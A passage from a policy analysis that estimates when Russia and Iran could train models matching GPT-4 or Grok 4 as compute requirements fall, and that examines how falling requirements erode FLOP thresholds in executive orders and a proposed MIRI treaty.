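Sber's executives now describe a much shorter lag. Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at the bank, told the state news site Vesti in October 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps 12 months behind the best American ones. Vesti's *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России* (2026) also quotes him as placing Russia at the level AI had reached at the start of the year, which would be a lag of nine months. He blames the lag on access to chips but sees an advantage in it, because a follower can develop models with far fewer resources.

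Others expect the gap to widen. Participants at a Moscow security conference in September agreed that a shortage of computing power would make it increasingly dramatic, according to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks that war, sanctions and emigration have already widened Russia's technological gap with other countries, though it is discussing the whole technology sector rather than language models in particular.

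Scher, Abecassis and colleagues guess in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States and China both stopped advancing AI, the next closest country would catch up with them in a couple of years. That country could easily be France or South Korea rather than Russia.

All of these are lags or directions rather than dates. The dates below are original calculations from assumed budgets, not published forecasts for Russia or Iran.

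### A formula for the wait

If a state's training budget stays constant and the compute needed for a given ability falls at a steady rate, the wait is:

years to wait = ln(target compute ÷ available compute) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

Training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A state that can put 3 × 10^24 FLOP into a final training run, about what Sber probably used for GigaChat 3, has a seventh of that. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls threefold a year, the state would have to wait 1.8 years (ln 7 ÷ ln 3) before it could train an equally capable model.

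The table applies the formula to GPT-4 and to a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, such as xAI's Grok 4. The projections count from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, and from July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Iran's budget of 10^23 FLOP is purely illustrative, because nobody outside the country knows how many modern chips it has.

| Budget for the final run | Model to match | 2-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
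|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 (Russia) | GPT-4 | 2.8 years, mid-2025 | 1.8 years, spring 2024 | 1.1 years, autumn 2023 |
| 3 × 10^24 (Russia) | Grok 4 | 7.4 years, late 2032 | 4.7 years, early 2030 | 2.9 years, spring 2028 |
| 10^23 (Iran, illustrative) | GPT-4 | 7.7 years, spring 2030 | 4.9 years, mid-2027 | 3.0 years, summer 2025 |
| 10^23 (Iran, illustrative) | Grok 4 | 12.3 years, late 2037 | 7.8 years, spring 2033 | 4.8 years, spring 2030 |

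The compute needed to reach a given capability probably falls two- to threefold a year for a state that trains alone, while the central estimate for the leading companies is sixfold. Sber's 39-month lag behind GPT-4 corresponds to a 1.8-fold fall a year. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since GigaChat 3 is probably better than GPT-4 and Sber could have matched GPT-4 earlier with less compute.

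The Iranian budget of 10^23 operations is tiny, since 32 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could perform that many in three months. If Iran has 1,000 smuggled H100s and a team able to use them, Russia's rows apply instead. The formula also assumes that the state's engineers are as good as the target model's developers were when they trained it. If the state's methods need twice as much compute, the wait grows by a year when compute requirements fall twofold each year, and by 0.6 years when they fall threefold. A state with no experienced team may never match the model, whatever date the formula gives.

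Compute requirements may fall much more slowly for developers who train only at small scales. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the MIT group's estimate that only a 2.6-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale, and converts this to about 9 percent a year. At that rate, Iran would need almost 60 years to match GPT-4. That is far too long, because it leaves out gains from better-chosen training text and the savings that a run of GPT-4's size would get from its scale.

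Sber's latest results present the opposite problem. If Frolov's estimate of 12 months is right and still holds for GigaChat 4, Sber matched Grok 4 by November 2026, only 16 months after Grok 4's release, with 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. That would require compute efficiency to improve 32-fold per year, more than five times the fastest rate in the table.

Sber's estimate is probably optimistic, given GigaChat 4's uneven test results, and Sber did not train the model entirely on its own if it used text from Chinese models. Grok 4 also took a lot of compute to train for its level of performance. If Russia only has to match GPT-5, which performed about as well with roughly 10^26 FLOP, the waits fall to 5.1, 3.2 and 2.0 years. Assuming compute requirements fall threefold a year, the projected date moves from early 2030 to late 2028.

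The formula seems to project dates that are too late for abilities that a state can train for directly or learn from other models' outputs. Its dates are more believable for broad ability that has to come from pretraining.

### What would move the dates

The next table starts from the case in which Russia matches Grok 4 in early 2030, with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and threefold yearly gains. Each row changes one assumption from January 2027.

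| Change | Russia matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| None | early 2030 |
| Russia's compute grows 1.6-fold a year | spring 2029 |
| Russia loses half its compute | autumn 2030 |
| Efficiency gains available to Russia slow to 1.57-fold a year | autumn 2034 |
| AI doubles the pace of research, and the results spread | summer 2028 |

If efficiency improves 3-fold a year and compute grows 1.6-fold, the combined gain is 4.8-fold a year. Sber increased its compute 1.6-fold between GigaChat 3 and GigaChat 4, but it may not be able to do so again. Even if half its chips broke down and it couldn't replace any, the delay would be less than eight months.

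Secrecy affects these dates most. Patel and Han measured the rate of 1.57-fold a year in small runs, for public data and public training recipes together. If outsiders learned nothing beyond these, Russia would wait more than four years longer. Scharre warned of such a slowdown in 2024, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun to withhold details of their best models. So far, Chinese companies have published enough to prevent it.

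If AI systems at a leading company find twice as many algorithmic improvements, Russia and Iran will match earlier frontier models sooner only if they learn what those improvements are. However, Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model able to automate AI research could make rapid algorithmic progress just by running, without a large training run. A state that stole or downloaded such a model could then find its own improvements, if it had enough compute for the experiments.

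### Why one compute figure is no longer enough

The formula applies a single rate of decline to all the compute needed for training. This is reasonable for GPT-4, whose ability came mainly from pretraining, but it fits recent models badly.

Reinforcement learning can change what a model does without changing its total compute much. GigaChat 3.5 probably took less pretraining compute than GigaChat 3.1, yet it scored 42.6 percent on real software bugs, compared with 8.6 percent for GigaChat 3.1. Such a gain can enter the formula only as a jump in efficiency after it has happened.

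Training runs with the same FLOP total can also take different amounts of time. Chips run far below their peak speed during reinforcement learning, so a 10^24 FLOP run that includes a lot of it can occupy a cluster for several times as long as one that is only pretraining. The extra time would be a bigger problem for a state with few chips than for a leading company.

Inference compute makes the projected dates earlier, because a model that thinks for longer can make up for some missing training. *Beyond Training* (2026) regards this substitution as the main way developers produce frontier capabilities today. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that a developer can cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more training compute. If a state made the reverse trade and used ten times as much inference compute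 per task, it could use a tenth to a hundredth of the training compute.

If compute requirements fall threefold a year, a state that trained a smaller model and gave it more thinking time would match an earlier frontier model 2.1 to 4.2 years sooner. The model would be expensive to run at scale, and extra thinking time can't supply facts that a small model never learned.

### Downloading comes years earlier

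A state willing to use somebody else's model faces none of these waits. The table compares that route with training its own model. Calculated dates are again based on compute requirements falling by a factor of three each year.

| Model to match | Download an equal | Russia trains one | Iran trains one (10^23 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2024 | November 2025 (actual) | mid-2027 |
| Grok 4 | by June 2026 | early 2030 | spring 2033 |

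The first download date is for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, and the second is for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was released five months after Grok 4, so an open-weight model equal to Grok 4 may well have existed before GLM-5.2.

For Russia, training its own GPT-4-level model took 17 months longer than downloading one, and matching Grok 4 could take more than three years longer. For Iran, the difference is three years for GPT-4 and almost seven for Grok 4. Open equivalents were already appearing quickly before GPT-4. Scharre counted 14 months for GPT-3 and seven for GPT-3.5, though 35 for the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold.

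On export controls, Scharre also noted that Chinese laboratories did not need to train large models if they could download them. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Putin's administration, has put less weight on the race to train models. When Herman Gref described Russia's lag at Sber's conference, Oreshkin replied that how a country uses a model was becoming much more important, Govorit Moskva reported.

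The training dates matter mainly if no one publishes models with the capabilities in question, for instance if every developer kept its best cyber or biology models closed from 2027 onwards.

### Fixed limits in laws and treaties

Falling requirements also weaken any rule that sets a permanent limit in FLOP. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which the Trump administration later revoked, required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. Scharre calculated that better chips alone would lower the cost of such a run from $155 million in 2024 to $30 million in 2029. With better algorithms as well, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would take only 10^24 FLOP in 2028 and cost less than $1 million.

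How a government should adjust the limit depends on why it set it. If models of that ability turn out to be dangerous, it has to lower the limit every year to keep covering them. If it only wants to watch the most advanced models, it may have to raise the limit as leaders use more compute. Scharre also considers leaving the limit at 10^26 FLOP. This would slow the spread of later, stronger models, because it would take about five years before 10^26 FLOP was enough to match the frontier abilities of 2028.

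By 2026, however, a limit of 10^26 would have missed most of Anthropic's new Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier.

The strictest proposal is a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, would have to be in monitored data centres.

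They chose 10^24 because it was slightly below the compute behind strong models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, and below the level at which they expected danger. The full treaty draft (2025) describes the margin as a buffer against algorithmic progress. By its calculation, 16 H100s running efficiently would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a secret group with an unmonitored cluster could not easily break the ban.

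The buffer doesn't last long if research continues. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that first took a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. After 4.2 years it takes only 10^22 FLOP, and nobody has to report a run that small. At sixfold a year, the requirement falls to 10^22 FLOP in 2.6 years. Barnett, also at MIRI, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year, and at 60-fold the same drop takes little more than a year.

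The limit on unmonitored clusters weakens in the same way. Scher and colleagues note that the size of cluster inspectors have to find would shrink threefold a year. Sixteen H100s would become about five after one year and one after two and a half. Eventually inspectors would have to watch consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong.

If Grok 4's level of capability is treated as dangerous, the compute needed to reach it would fall below a ban threshold fixed at 10^24 FLOP in 2034 if requirements fall twofold a year, in early 2031 if they fall threefold, and in late 2028 if they fall sixfold. Iran's illustrative budget of 10^23 FLOP is already below that threshold. On the draft's assumptions, a cluster of 16 H100s could complete a training run of that size in 73 days. If requirements fall threefold a year, the resulting model could match GPT-4 by mid-2027.

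For this reason the proposal also bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. If the ban worked perfectly, efficiency would stop improving and the 10^24 limit would continue to correspond to the same level of capability. But Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspection, and that states may not let inspectors into classified programmes. Russia and Iran are obvious candidates to take in such researchers and to keep inspectors out of their classified programmes.

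A treaty body could also lower the limit as methods improve. Under the draft, its director-general could do so immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the executive council would have to agree. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change. By contrast, the European Commission can update the FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act without full approval from Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). The Commission can do this because it regulates companies in its own market, whereas a treaty between rivals needs rules that neither can change alone.

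Even if it is lowered on schedule, a limit on training compute is a poor measure for states that build on existing models, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The MIRI draft does set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of older models, since no one can recall weights that are already public.

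A state could train Qwen3-235B-A22B on about 76 billion tokens before reaching the 10^22 FLOP reporting threshold, far more than the roughly 4 billion DeepSeek used to teach its smaller models to reason. *Beyond Training* adds that monitoring how people run models would not be a lasting solution if it relied on compute alone, because the compute needed to run a capable model is also falling.

Training could also move to sites that inspectors are not monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites. About 1,000 H100s at a single site could complete a run the size of GigaChat 3's in three months, and according to the MIRI draft, it is unclear how easily governments could find a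 data centre of that size.
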